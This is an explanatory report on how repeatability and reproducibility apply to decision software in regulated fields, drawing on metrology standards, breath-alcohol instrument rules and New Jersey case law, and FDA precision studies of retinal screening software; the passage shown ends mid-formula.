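# Repeatability requirements for AI systems with decision authority in regulated domains

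## What repeatability means and when software holds decision authority

Repeatability is the closeness of results when the same system processes the same case again under the same conditions. The term comes from metrology, the science of measurement, where it describes instruments such as balances and procedures such as chemical assays. Regulators now face the question of whether software that grants loans, screens patients for disease or sets a drug dose would give the same answer if it processed the same case again. A conventional program usually would, but a system built on a large language model may not, because such systems normally generate text with some randomness.

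Suppose a bank uses such a system to decide applications for small loans. A clerk submits an application, and the system approves it. Ten minutes later, after a dropped connection, the clerk resubmits the identical file, and the system refuses it. Neither the applicant's circumstances nor the bank's lending policy has changed.

Regulators have several reasons to care whether a system gives the same answer each time it processes the same file. If it doesn't, two applicants with identical files can get different answers for a reason that appears in neither file. On appeal, a reviewer who reruns a refused application and gets an approval has learned little about whether the refusal was a mistake. An applicant who understands the system can also keep applying until it approves. If each run independently approves with probability 0.6, three attempts produce at least one approval about 94% of the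 time. An auditor who reruns last year's decisions cannot easily tell a tampered record from ordinary variation. Finally, a regulator who approves a product based on one set of test results is using them as a guide to later use, which is reasonable only if somebody knows how much the results would change on a second run.

Chance can still be a legitimate way to decide. Public bodies sometimes openly allocate school places or visas by lottery. The problem in the loan case is that the bank presents the outcome as a judgement on the applicant.

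### Definitions from measurement

The International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains for eight international organisations, is the standard reference for these terms. It defines *measurement repeatability* as measurement precision under repeatability conditions, where precision refers to the spread of repeated results. Those conditions are: the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, with repeated measurements on the same or similar objects over a short time. *Measurement reproducibility* is precision when locations, operators and measuring systems differ. A note adds that a specification should give, as far as is practical, the conditions that changed and those that did not. A claim that a system is "reproducible" is therefore incomplete unless it states which conditions varied.

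These definitions belong to the third edition, which JCGM published in 2008 and reissued with minor corrections in 2012. JCGM is preparing a fourth and, according to the minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026), decided in January 2026 to send the final draft to its member organisations for a six-month vote. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) is the same draft, and its ballot ran from 21 April to 14 July. The draft keeps entries for both repeatability and reproducibility.

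The other source is a standard usually cited as ISO 5725. Its first part, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), defines the two terms in nearly the same way and treats them as the ends of a range. The spread of results is smallest under repeatability conditions, where every influence on the result stays constant, and largest under reproducibility conditions, where some or all of the influences vary. Intermediate conditions, such as the same laboratory on another day, fall between the two. The difference that matters for software is that ISO's reproducibility conditions require the same method everywhere, whereas JCGM allows different measuring systems to follow different procedures. A bank that compares last year's model with this year's is studying reproducibility in JCGM's sense, but arguably not in ISO's, since a new model may well count as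 a new method.

The two kinds of spread are connected by a short formula:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Here s_r is the repeatability standard deviation, the typical scatter of results within one laboratory. The between-laboratory standard deviation, s_L, measures how much the laboratories' averages would differ even if each took enough measurements for its own scatter to average out. The reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, is the scatter of single results from different laboratories. The squares add because the formula treats the two sources of error as independent.

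To estimate these quantities, several laboratories each measure the same material several times. *Results of an interlaboratory method performance study for the size determination*, a study of silver nanoparticles in chicken meat, shows the arithmetic. The variance within laboratories gives s_r² directly. Subtracting it from the mean square between laboratories, then dividing by three, the number of results per laboratory in that calculation, gives s_L². Before these calculations, the study excluded laboratories with consistently high bias or variance and removed statistical outliers. This is accepted practice in metrology, where an outlier may come from a spilled sample. An evaluator of decision software should be much more reluctant to exclude outliers, because each unusual run is a decision that some applicant would have received.

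The spread may also depend on what the laboratory is measuring. *Reproducibility of antimicrobial test methods*, which uses the same formula, fits both variances as functions of the tested agent's strength instead of giving one figure for the method. The problem is greater for decision software, because its outputs may never vary on easy cases but vary a great deal on hard ones.

From s_r comes the figure that laboratories use day to day. ISO defines the repeatability limit, r, as the difference that two results under repeatability conditions should not exceed, with 95% probability. For normally distributed errors it follows in two steps. The difference between two independent results has variance s_r² + s_r², hence a standard deviation of √2 × s_r. A normal variable stays within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, and 1.96 × √2 is 2.77, so

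r ≈ 2.8 × s_r

Suppose a method for measuring lead in drinking water has s_r = 0.5 and s_L = 1.2 micrograms per litre. Then s_R = √(0.25 + 1.44) = 1.3. Two results from one laboratory should lie within about 1.4 of each other, while two from different laboratories can differ by about 3.6 without cause for concern. *Development and validation of qualitative SYBR®Green Real-Time PCR for detection and discrimination*, which validates a genetic test for *Listeria* bacteria, states that an analyst should treat two values further apart than the limit r as suspicious.

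### From measured values to yes-or-no decisions

The *Listeria* test gives a yes-or-no result, but its validation calculated r on continuous quantities behind that result, such as the number of copying cycles before a signal appears. It did so because ISO 5725 covers only methods that yield a single value on a continuous scale. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (Part 2, third edition, December 2025) sets out how to estimate s_r and s_R, and the final draft of that edition assumes an approximately normal distribution. Approvals and refusals are neither values on a continuous scale nor approximately normally distributed.

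The draft fourth edition of the VIM partly closes the gap with a new chapter on nominal properties, such as blood group, whose categories have no order. ISO/IEC list an entry there for "examination uncertainty" but none for the repeatability of an examination. Metrologists have also begun to look at AI. JCGM record a workshop in November 2025 where participants pointed to the need for a shared AI terminology and to the relevance of uncertainty when AI systems classify things. For now, anyone who wants a repeatability figure for decisions has to derive it from elementary probability.

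That is not hard. Suppose a system approves a given case with probability p each time it runs. Two runs disagree if the first approves and the second refuses, which has probability p(1−p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. So

probability of disagreement = 2p(1−p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 50% when p is one half. The formula and the ISO definitions both assume that the runs are independent. If a system stores its first answer and returns it to anyone who submits the same file, the test will show no disagreement because it only measures retrieval of the stored answer.

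The disagreement rate of a system is this probability averaged over cases. Systems with the same approval rate can have very different disagreement rates. Suppose two systems each approve 60% of 1,000 applicants. The steady system approves the same 600 people every time, so its disagreement rate is 0. The lottery system approves each applicant with probability 0.6 on every run, regardless of what is in the file, so its disagreement rate is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. If the bank runs all 1,000 files through the lottery system twice, about 360 people get two approvals, 160 get two refusals, and 480 get one of each. A manager who monitors only the approval rate would see about 60% from both systems.

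Real systems probably fall somewhere between. Say a third system always approves 500 applicants, always refuses 300, and in effect tosses a coin for the remaining 200. It too approves 60% on average. Its disagreement rate is only 10%, but all of that comes from 200 people, for whom the rate is 50%. The general relation is

disagreement rate = 2m(1−m) − 2V

where m is the average approval probability and V is the variance of p from case to case. With m = 0.6 the first term is always 48%. The more sharply a system separates its cases into sure approvals and sure refusals, the larger V becomes and the lower the disagreement rate falls. It also follows that nobody can work out the disagreement rate from the approval rate alone. Someone has to run cases more than once; how many cases and how many runs is a question for the evidence file near the end of the report.

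The disagreement rate can be related to the metrology measures. If an approval is coded as 1 and a refusal as 0, the variance between runs of one case is p(1−p). The average of this variance over cases corresponds to s_r², and the disagreement rate is exactly twice that average. The repeatability limit does not carry over. For the lottery system, s_r is 0.49, which gives a limit of about 1.4. Two results coded 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so the limit would never flag a pair of decisions as suspicious.

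Measuring the spread of an underlying score, as the *Listeria* validation did, is also not enough. Suppose a credit score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points and the bank approves anyone who scores 600 or more. An applicant whose average score is 615 gets inconsistent decisions in about 0.3% of pairs of runs, compared with about 27% at an average of 605 and 50% at exactly 600. Halving the noise would narrow the band of affected applicants, but the rate at exactly 600 would still be 50%. Even when s_r is small, the overall rate of inconsistent decisions therefore depends on how many people score near the cutoff.

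Reproducibility also applies to decisions. If one server approves a case with probability p and another with probability q, one run on each will produce different decisions with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p). If the first server always approves the case and the second always refuses it, each is perfectly repeatable, but the two disagree every time.

### Six properties that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "consistent" or "deterministic" AI often run several properties together. The table sets them apart, with the loan system as the example.

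| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same input and internal state always give exactly the same output | A repayment calculator returns the same monthly sum, to the cent, for the same loan amount, rate and term |
| Replay | Re-running a recorded decision later gives the recorded output | An auditor in October loads the file, software version and random seed stored in March, and gets March's refusal again |
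| Repeatability | Results stay close when the same case runs again under the same conditions | A clerk submits one file twenty times in an hour and gets twenty approvals, though the wording of the explanations varies |
| Reproducibility | Results stay close when stated conditions change | Servers in Dublin and Frankfurt both approve the file |
| Input robustness | The decision stays the same under changes to the input that should not matter | The approval survives a change from "€36,000 a year" to "€3,000 a month" |
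| Accuracy | Results lie close to the truth, or to an accepted reference value | Nearly all the applicants whom the system approves repay, and nearly all those whom it refuses would have defaulted |

A system can have most of these properties without being accurate. A credit system that refuses every applicant is deterministic, repeatable, reproducible on any server and unaffected by paraphrase, but it is useless for judging credit. ISO explains in a note to its definition of precision that precision depends only on the distribution of random errors and has no relation to the true value.

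However, if each case has one right answer and two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A system's average error rate is therefore at least half its disagreement rate, so the lottery system, with a disagreement rate of 48%, must be wrong at least 24% of the time. A system with a disagreement rate of zero could still have any number of errors.

Replay, the ability to reproduce a past result exactly, is the property most often mistaken for a stronger one. Computers usually produce "random" numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence. A lottery that records its seed can reproduce every past draw. An auditor can use this to confirm that the record is genuine, but it doesn't help an applicant whose result would have been different under another seed.

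The bank could go further and derive the seed from the application number. Every resubmission under that number would then get the same answer, and the measured disagreement rate would fall from 48% to zero, but the decision would still have nothing to do with the applicant's finances. To expose this, an evaluator has to test input robustness by changing something that should be irrelevant, such as the application number. Repeatability that a developer achieves by holding an arbitrary choice constant deserves much less credit than repeatability that comes from the facts of the case, and evaluators can't distinguish the two by only repeating identical runs.

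The result of a repeatability test also depends on where the "case" begins. Re-running software on a stored photograph of an eye tests only the software, while photographing the eye again adds variation from the camera, the operator and the patient's movement. A metrologist may consider the new photograph the more natural repeat, because the eye is what is being measured.

### How a language model produces a decision

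A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. Most of those discussed here are language models. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The software divides each score by the temperature before converting it into a probability, so a low temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. For example, if the next token is "approve" with probability 0.6 and "refuse" with probability 0.4 at temperature 1, the probabilities become about 0.69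 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, here "approve".

For this one-token decision, the disagreement probability is 48% at temperature 1, about 43% at 0.5 and 0% at 0. In real use, a model may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it reaches a verdict, and each token affects those that follow, so one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. Even at temperature zero, small numerical differences inside the computer can change the output in practice. Where temperature zero does make the output repeatable, it resembles the frozen lottery in one respect. A model that puts "approve" at 0.51 and "refuse" at 0.49 will approve every time, and the user will not see how close the decision was.

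### Decision authority

How much repeatability matters depends on what happens to the output. Software has decision authority when its output takes effect, or triggers a legal or clinical consequence, without a person deciding the case afresh. This authority is best treated as a scale. At the lower end, the system provides information, such as a summary of a loan applicant's debts, and a loan officer reads the file and decides. Supervised action is further up, where the system proposes a refusal and the officer confirms it, or has an hour to stop it before the letter goes out. Autonomous action is at the top, where the system sends the refusal itself and no one at the bank looks at the file unless the applicant complains.

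The middle of the scale is difficult because the word "supervised" does not specify what the supervisor does. An officer who confirms 95% of proposals may be judging each file carefully and finding the system good, or may be confirming proposals without reviewing them. The confirmation rate does not distinguish the two, but variation between runs can help. When the system has produced both an approval and a refusal for the same file, a bank can show the approval to some officers and the refusal to other, comparable officers. If their final decisions follow the proposals, the officers are passing the system's variation on to the applicant, and to that extent the software holds the authority, whatever the bank's procedures state.

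The law can also give a system decision authority, even when the system doesn't automate the action that follows. A breath-alcohol instrument only reports a number, but where driving above a set alcohol concentration is an offence, a reading over the limit can provide most of the evidence needed for a conviction, and no officer or judge can measure the same breath again.

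## Breath-alcohol instruments: two readings that must agree

An evidential breath analyser measures the alcohol in exhaled breath accurately enough for a court to rely on the figure. Police also carry simpler screening devices, which give only a preliminary result. Nobody can measure the same breath again later, so regulators rely instead on laboratories testing the instrument with gas of known alcohol concentration before police use it. Many jurisdictions also take two breath samples from the driver and compare the readings.

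The international model for the laboratory tests is *Evidential breath analysers* (2021), usually called R 126. It comes from the International Organisation of Legal Metrology (OIML), which drafts model regulations for its member states. The US counterpart is *Highway Safety Programs; Model Specifications for Devices to Measure Breath Alcohol* (1993), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). States don't have to follow it, but the federal Volpe Center tests devices against it before NHTSA lists them as conforming. OIML uses milligrams of alcohol per litre of breath and NHTSA uses grams per 210 litres, so the usual US driving limit of 0.08 is about 0.38 mg/L.

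### From type approval to a single test

A manufacturer first submits at least one production instrument for type approval. In Part 2 of R 126, OIML tells the laboratory to test it at eight alcohol concentrations, from almost nothing to 1.90 mg/L, at least 20 times in a row at each. Every result must fall within the maximum permissible error, which is 0.020 mg/L or 5% of the reference value, whichever is greater. For repeatability, the standard deviation of each set must also be at most one third of that error, or 0.0067 mg/L at a concentration of 0.40 mg/L. The instrument shows three decimal places during these tests but drops the third in ordinary use, so 0.427 becomes 0.42.

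The laboratory then changes the conditions one at a time. It runs a portable instrument at −10 °C and at 45 °C, varies the simulated breath from 1.5 to 4.5 litres, and alternates strong samples with weak ones to check whether alcohol remains in the instrument. It also repeats a set of ten measurements every two weeks for six months, during which the average error at 0.40 mg/L may not shift by more than 0.020 mg/L. Nobody may adjust the instrument until the programme is over.

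NHTSA requires less repeatability than OIML. NHTSA's laboratory takes ten measurements at each of 0.020, 0.040, 0.080 and 0.160 g per 210 L. The average must be within 0.005 of the true value (0.008 at the top concentration), and the standard deviation must be below 0.0042. That standard deviation is 0.020 mg/L, three times what OIML allows near the driving limit. Because ten measurements is a small sample, an instrument with a real standard deviation of 0.005 would pass the standard deviation test at any one concentration about 30% of the time, but at all four less than 1% of the time.

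Type approval covers the design. Each instrument must then pass an initial verification, with the same error limits, and later verifications at intervals that each country chooses. Once an instrument is in service, OIML relaxes the permissible error to 0.030 mg/L or 7.5%. In calibration, which is separate from verification, a technician runs samples of known concentration through the instrument to establish how its signal relates to the amount of alcohol. Adjusting the instrument afterward requires breaking a seal.

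The instrument checks its own operation before and after measuring a driver's breath. It must reject a breath shorter than three seconds or smaller than 1.2 litres, because the alcohol concentration rises during an exhalation and levels off only towards the end, when the air comes from deep in the lungs. It must also detect alcohol left in the mouth by a recent drink or mouthwash, which can raise the reading above the level in the lungs.

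### How far apart two readings may be

Mouth alcohol fades quickly, which is one reason to ask for a second breath a few minutes later. OIML leaves the choice to national law but describes two ways of comparing the results. Under one, the instrument cancels the test if the readings differ by more than 0.10 mg/L or 20% of the smaller one, whichever is greater. Under the other, it cancels the test if the rate of change reaches 3% per minute. A fall from 0.50 to 0.46 mg/L in two minutes is 4% per minute, so the rate rule would cancel a test that the difference rule accepts.

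Many US states also require duplicate readings to agree, but the margin varies. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), many states use 0.01 g per 210 L, while the National Safety Council, a non-profit, recommends a difference of no more than 0.02 between the highest and lowest readings. The Council's figure is almost the same as OIML's 0.10 mg/L. When a pair falls outside the margin, the officer takes another sample or discards the test, depending on the state.

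Suppose readings from one person have a standard deviation of 0.005, including variation from both the instrument and the person's breathing. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.005, or about 0.0071. A gap of 0.02 is 2.8 times that, and about 0.5% of fault-free pairs will exceed it. The table adds cases where a fault, such as mouth alcohol, shifts only one reading.

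| Shift in one reading | Pairs outside a 0.01 margin | Pairs outside a 0.02 margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 99.8% | 92% |

The 0.02 margin rarely invalidates a sound test, but it misses most faults of 0.01 and half of those of 0.02. A state that chooses a 0.01 margin catches far more of these faults but must repeat about one sound test in six.

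A duplicate reading is also a weak check for noise. If the instrument's standard deviation were 0.02, four times what it should be, 52% of pairs would still agree within 0.02. An officer who could try up to three pairs would have an 89% chance of getting at least one that agreed. A rule that allows repeats therefore needs to cap the number of attempts, and a court needs to know about the failed ones.

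### Readings close to the legal limit

Two readings can agree exactly and still leave it unclear whether the driver was above or below the limit. With the same standard deviation of 0.005, a driver whose true concentration is 0.078 has a 34% chance of a single reading of 0.080 or more. If the law uses the lower of two readings, the chance falls to about 12%, assuming the two errors are independent.

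Under JCGM 106, a guide to measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment, an authority can compare the reading directly with the limit or add a guard band, a margin between the legal limit and the reading at which it acts. The guide gives the example of a police radar with a relative uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a car has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should act only on readings of 107 km/h or more.

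For the breath test, a guard band of 0.008 would mean prosecuting only at readings of 0.088 and above. Drivers just under the limit would have at most about a 5% chance of being prosecuted. But a driver whose true level is 0.085, which is over the limit, would escape prosecution 73% of the time, compared with 16% without the guard band. A legislature or a court has to decide which error is worse, because the choice is not a statistical one.

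Dropping the third decimal stops a reading of 0.079 from rounding up to 0.08, but it gives no guard band at a limit of 0.08, since a reading of 0.080 still comes out as 0.08. An alternative test in NHTSA's specifications has a stronger effect. Eight volunteers drink measured amounts of alcohol and give both blood and breath samples. At a blood alcohol of 0.100 on the fitted line, the breath result must be between 0.080 and 0.100, so the instrument may read lower than blood on average at that level, but not higher.

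### Agreement in *State v. Chun*

*Chun* began when twenty people charged with drunk driving in Middlesex County, New Jersey, challenged the Alcotest 7110, an instrument made by Draeger. The Alcotest measures each breath in two ways, by how much infrared light the alcohol absorbs and by the current it produces in a fuel cell. Two breaths give four readings. If they agree, the instrument reports the lowest, with the third decimal dropped. If they don't, the test requires a third breath.

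Since 1984, New Jersey had required two readings to agree within 0.01. In an earlier Alcotest case, a trial court misdescribed the tolerance, doubling it. The state official who had set the original tolerance knew the arithmetic was wrong, but the state had Draeger reprogram the instrument to match the court's description. The new version accepted readings up to 0.01 or 10% either side of their average, whichever was greater. The change was meant partly to reduce the number of third breaths, which almost disappeared.

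The New Jersey Supreme Court restored the narrower range. All four readings must lie within 0.005 or 5% of their average, whichever is greater. In one of the court's worked examples, the first breath gives 0.089 and 0.080 and the second gives 0.091 and 0.084. The average is 0.086, so the permitted range is 0.081 to 0.091. The reading of 0.080 falls outside it, so the result is inadmissible as proof that the driver exceeded the limit. Under the doubled range, 0.076 to 0.096, the instrument would have accepted all four readings and reported 0.08, which is enough for a conviction.

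The state argued that the wider range had not affected any defendant's rights. The court disagreed, because some drivers had missed a third test that might have cleared them or revealed a faulty machine. It ordered prosecutors to recalculate the tolerance in every pending case. One of the state's own experts estimated that a range of 5% either side would require further samples from about 5% more people. That seems a small burden when a single printed number can be enough to convict someone.

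### Errors that both readings share

Comparing readings reveals only errors that affect them differently. In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), ten years after *Chun*, the New Jersey Supreme Court considered an error that could affect all of them alike. To calibrate an Alcotest, a technician heats a solution of alcohol to 34 °C and feeds its vapour to the instrument in place of breath. The temperature determines how much alcohol the vapour holds, so New Jersey's procedure called for a separate thermometer, traceable to the standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to confirm that the solution was within 0.2 °C of the target.

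Prosecutors charged a state police coordinator with skipping this check and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. The machines he had calibrated had tested 20,667 people. Suppose that during one of those calibrations the solution was too cool and its vapour held 8% less alcohol than the technician assumed. The instrument would then read too high, and a driver at 0.075 would get about 0.082 from both sensors on both breaths. Because all four readings would agree, taking more breaths would not reveal the error.

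The state replied that the Alcotest had two other temperature probes and that ten safeguards would have to fail at once. But Draeger made and calibrated both probes, and the judge who heard the evidence found that three fairly minor errors could produce an undetected miscalibration. The court ruled that results from instruments calibrated without the extra thermometer were inadmissible, although no other state using the Alcotest required one. The thermometer was valuable because it was independent of the manufacturer, and taking another reading on the same instrument does not provide that independence.

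The Alcotest's two sensors are less independent than they appear. Fuel cells react more slowly as they age, and the instrument then underestimates the alcohol. When the Alcotest detects this drift in a control test, its software raises the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the two sensors. For example, infrared readings of 0.090 and fuel-cell readings of 0.078 on both breaths fail the court's agreement test. With the full correction, the fuel-cell figure becomes 0.081, the readings pass, and the reported result is 0.08. The corrected figure may well be more accurate, but part of the agreement now comes from the software. A report from Seton Hall Law calls the two measures "highly interdependent". In *Chun*, the court accepted that the correction undercut Draeger's marketing but still found the instrument reliable, and it required recalibration every six months.

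A reference sample close to the time of the test is a better defence against shared error. OIML allows but does not require countries to build a certified-gas check into each measurement cycle. *Evidential breath analysers* (2025), from Australia's National Measurement Institute, goes further. It replaces OIML's optional clause on duplicate samples and sensors with one on "sample and accuracy confirmation", which covers drift or a shift in accuracy as well as mouth alcohol.

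Good records limit the damage when a shared error gets through. In a later appeal about the same coordinator, the parties before the New Jersey Supreme Court disagreed over the availability of a 180-page spreadsheet listing the solution changes and calibrations on all the state's Alcotests from November 2008 to June 2016. A defendant needs such a list to find out whether an old conviction relied on a suspect calibration.

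### Controlling the software

The *Chun* litigation also opened the Alcotest's source code to outside experts. The most serious defect arose when a subject gave a third breath. The program had set aside memory for four readings, but three breaths produce six, and the overflow altered the second fuel-cell value. If that value was the lowest, the instrument reported the next lowest instead. The same six readings would always produce the same error, so a repeatability test could not expose it. The error also arose only after the first two breaths had disagreed, which the doubled tolerance had made rare.

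Code review had limits too. Neither independent expert noticed the drift correction, which came to light only when a Draeger programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The defendants' expert alleged thousands of programming errors, but the court regarded most of them as matters of style or theory and gave more weight to tests in which the instrument correctly measured known solutions. It still ordered the state to have the memory error corrected, restore a disabled function for detecting catastrophic errors, lock the software so that only the manufacturer could change it, print the version number on every report and announce future revisions publicly.

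Legal metrology makes several of these measures routine. Under R 126, the software must carry a version number and a checksum or hash, a short code calculated from the software that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the program. The approval certificate records the version number and the code. The instrument checks its software at least every time it starts and must not take measurements if it detects a change. Installing a new version counts as modifying the instrument, so police cannot use its results in court until an authority has verified the instrument again and renewed the seals.

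By default, however, OIML has the laboratory examine the software only by reviewing its documentation and testing its functions. The laboratory inspects the code only if a national authority asks for a stricter level. At the default level, a laboratory would have found the Alcotest's memory error only if it had happened to test three breaths with the lowest reading in the position that triggered it.

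OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023), known as D 31, supplies the common vocabulary for scales, fuel pumps and other instruments. It defines an audit trail (a time-stamped record of events such as software updates and changed settings) and an event counter that nobody can reset. In Europe, WELMEC, the cooperation of legal metrology authorities, gives more detailed advice in its *Software Guide* (2026), or Guide 7.2. An examiner lists everything in the instrument that needs protection and checks each item against a set of known forms of attack. The manufacturer can adopt a ready-made defence from WELMEC's *Acceptable Solutions* (2026) or justify its own with a risk assessment. This approach is a considerable change, and WELMEC suggests the 2025 guide as a fallback for 18 months. The 2026 guide is advisory and has no chapter on breath analysers,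 though countries may apply it to instruments covered by their national rules.

Identification, sealing and logging establish that the software in the police station is the software the laboratory tested. They do not make an instrument repeatable, but without them the laboratory's 20 measurements at each concentration would be weak evidence about a reading taken years later.

Machine learning somewhat strains this arrangement, and legal metrology has only begun to deal with it. D 31 defines a "dynamic module" as software whose behaviour depends on predefined parameters that may change during use, and notes that such modules may involve machine learning. The terminology in WELMEC's 2026 guide has no entry for machine learning. A trained model whose parameters stay fixed poses no special difficulty, since a hash can cover the parameters along with the program. If the model keeps learning in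 service, the laboratory's results apply to parameters the instrument no longer uses. An audit trail could record every update, but someone would still have to repeat the measurements to check whether the updated instrument met its error and repeatability limits.

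## Retinal screening software: measuring agreement across operators and cameras

Developers of retinal screening software photograph the same patients several times and check whether the software returns the same result. Because the software examines a living eye, they have no reference sample like the gas of known concentration that a laboratory can use to test a breath analyser repeatedly.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can lead to blindness but often causes no symptoms at first, so people with diabetes need regular screening. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. An operator takes two photographs of each eye and uploads them to a server, where the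 software checks their quality and looks for disease. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, a positive result comes with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist, and a negative one with an instruction to rescreen in 12 months. The software therefore has the most decision authority over patients with negative results, because a specialist will examine those with positive results, while the others may go a year before anyone looks at their retinas again.

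### The US rule

IDx-DR had no predecessor, so the FDA created a new category for it, the "retinal diagnostic software device". The rule for this category, 21 CFR 886.1100, requires manufacturers to report the software's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flags) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). They must also provide clinical data on "variability in output performance" due to the user and the camera. Each performance figure needs a confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

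The rule also forbids manufacturers from assuming, without good reason, that several samples from one patient are independent. A person's two eyes have been exposed to diabetes for the same length of time and often have similar cataracts. If the result for one eye always matched the result for the other, 264 eyes would provide no more information than 132 people, and an interval calculated as if all 264 were independent would be about 29% too narrow.

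The rule sets no numerical limit on variability, and its wording permits weak tests. A manufacturer could compare only the software's specificity across operators, which may match even if the software clears different people for each operator. Both IDx and Eyenuk, a later entrant to the category, instead examined the same people repeatedly.

### Ten examinations each for 24 people

The FDA's decision summary, available in full in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes a main study of 900 people at 10 primary care sites. IDx's software had to exceed 85.0% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and it achieved 87.4% and 89.5%. The summary lists no acceptance criterion for the separate precision study.

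That study involved 24 people who had already been through the imaging protocol, 12 with more than mild retinopathy and 12 without. Each repeated the whole protocol ten times, with three operators and two cameras of the same model, the Topcon NW400. Operators were told to wait at least 15 minutes between examinations. The software rejected five of the 240 resulting image sets for poor quality, all from one person, and IDx left them out of the analysis. Twenty-three people got the same result every time, and the other got nine negatives and one positive. So 234 of the remaining 235 results matched the person's usual result, the 99.6% agreement reported in the summary.

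Other reasonable measures make the variation look larger. For the person with nine negatives and one positive, 9 of the 45 pairs of results disagree, or 20%. Averaged over all 24 people, the disagreement rate is 0.8%. If a rejected image set counts as an outcome, the person with five rejections has 25 disagreeing pairs out of 45, and the average rises to 3.1%. Rejections matter because the clinic must then retake the photographs or refer the patient anyway.

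The sample is also smaller than the number of image sets suggests, because only 24 people were tested. One of them got inconsistent results, and the 95% interval for that share runs from about 0.1% to 21%, so the study can't rule out that ten examinations would produce an inconsistent result for a fifth of such patients. The rate depends heavily on how many participants were close to the boundary between mild and more than mild disease, where a slightly different photograph is most likely to change the result, but the summary doesn't report that number.

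### Average positive and negative agreement

Eyenuk's EyeArt gives two results for each eye, one for more than mild retinopathy and one for vision-threatening retinopathy, which means severe or more advanced damage, or swelling at the centre of the retina. In its filing for version 2.2.0 (K223357), Eyenuk asked to add the Topcon NW400 to the cameras that clinics could use. The FDA's clearance summary (2023) gives separate figures for repeatability and reproducibility, which the IDx-DR study combined.

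The precision analysis covered 264 eyes of 132 people. To measure repeatability, one operator examined each person at least three times with one camera. To measure reproducibility, three operators each examined the person at least once, each with a different camera of the same model. Because the operator and the camera changed together, the results can't show which of them caused a disagreement. Separating their effects would require each operator to use each camera.

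Eyenuk reported average positive agreement (APA) and average negative agreement (ANA). The summary doesn't give formulas, but the usual definitions use pairs of runs on the same eye. Let a be the number of pairs with two positive results, d the number with two negative results, and b and c the numbers with a positive only on the first run or only on the second. Then

APA = 2a / (2a + b + c)

ANA = 2d / (2d + b + c)

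APA is the probability that a second run is positive, given that the first was, if the order of the runs is random. ANA is the same for negatives. Suppose an operator photographs 100 eyes twice, and the software gives two positives for 4 eyes, two negatives for 90, and one of each for 6. The two runs agree for 94% of eyes, and ANA is 180/186, or 97%. But APA is 8/14, or 57%, so a positive result is only slightly more likely than not to recur. Overall agreement is still high because most of the eyes are healthy.

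Eyenuk calculated APA only for eyes in which expert graders had found the condition, and ANA only for eyes in which they had not. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Condition | Measure | Repeatability (one operator, one camera) | Reproducibility (three operators, three cameras) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | APA | 100.0% (98.2–100.0) | 100.0% (96.4–100.0) |
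| More than mild retinopathy | ANA | 98.9% (97.6–99.7) | 97.2% (92.3–100.0) |
| Vision-threatening retinopathy | APA | 100.0% (94.9–100.0) | 100.0% (75.8–100.0) |
| Vision-threatening retinopathy | ANA | 99.5% (98.8–100.0) | 93.3% (87.3–97.7) |

The largest difference is in negative agreement (ANA) for vision-threatening disease, which was 99.5% with one operator and camera but 93.3% with three of each. The disagreement rate is 2q(1 − ANA), where q is the share of results that are negative. In the accuracy part of the study, EyeArt cleared 91.6% of eyes without vision-threatening disease when it used this camera. If q was about the same in the precision study, two runs disagreed about 0.9% of the time with the same operator and camera, and about 12% of the time with different ones. Whether some patients got a false alarm would depend on who examined them and with which camera.

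The true gap could be smaller. The summary describes separate repeatability and reproducibility cohorts, so the two figures may come from different patients. Eyenuk also compared the Topcon with two Canon models and found a negative agreement of 96.4% for vision-threatening disease, higher than the 93.3% among Topcon cameras. Switching models should change the results at least as much as switching cameras of the same model, so part of the gap may come from chance or from differences between the operators.

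Positive agreement does not reflect consistent misses. If the software misses a diseased eye on every run, that eye adds nothing to a, b or c and so does not affect APA. In the comparison between camera models, for example, EyeArt detected 30 of 31 eyes with vision-threatening disease on each type of camera, yet APA was 100%. It would also have been 100% if the software had missed the same 15 eyes both times.

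### A perfect score from a small sample

For vision-threatening disease, the APA of 100% across operators and cameras has an interval with a lower bound of 75.8%. Eyenuk calculated most of the other intervals with a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the study's participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the agreement each time. The spread of the recalculated figures gives the interval. Eyenuk could not use this method here because every pair in the data agreed, so every redrawn sample would agree too and the interval would be 100% to 100%.

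For perfect scores, Eyenuk therefore used the Wilson method. If all n results agree, its lower limit at 95% confidence is

n / (n + 3.84)

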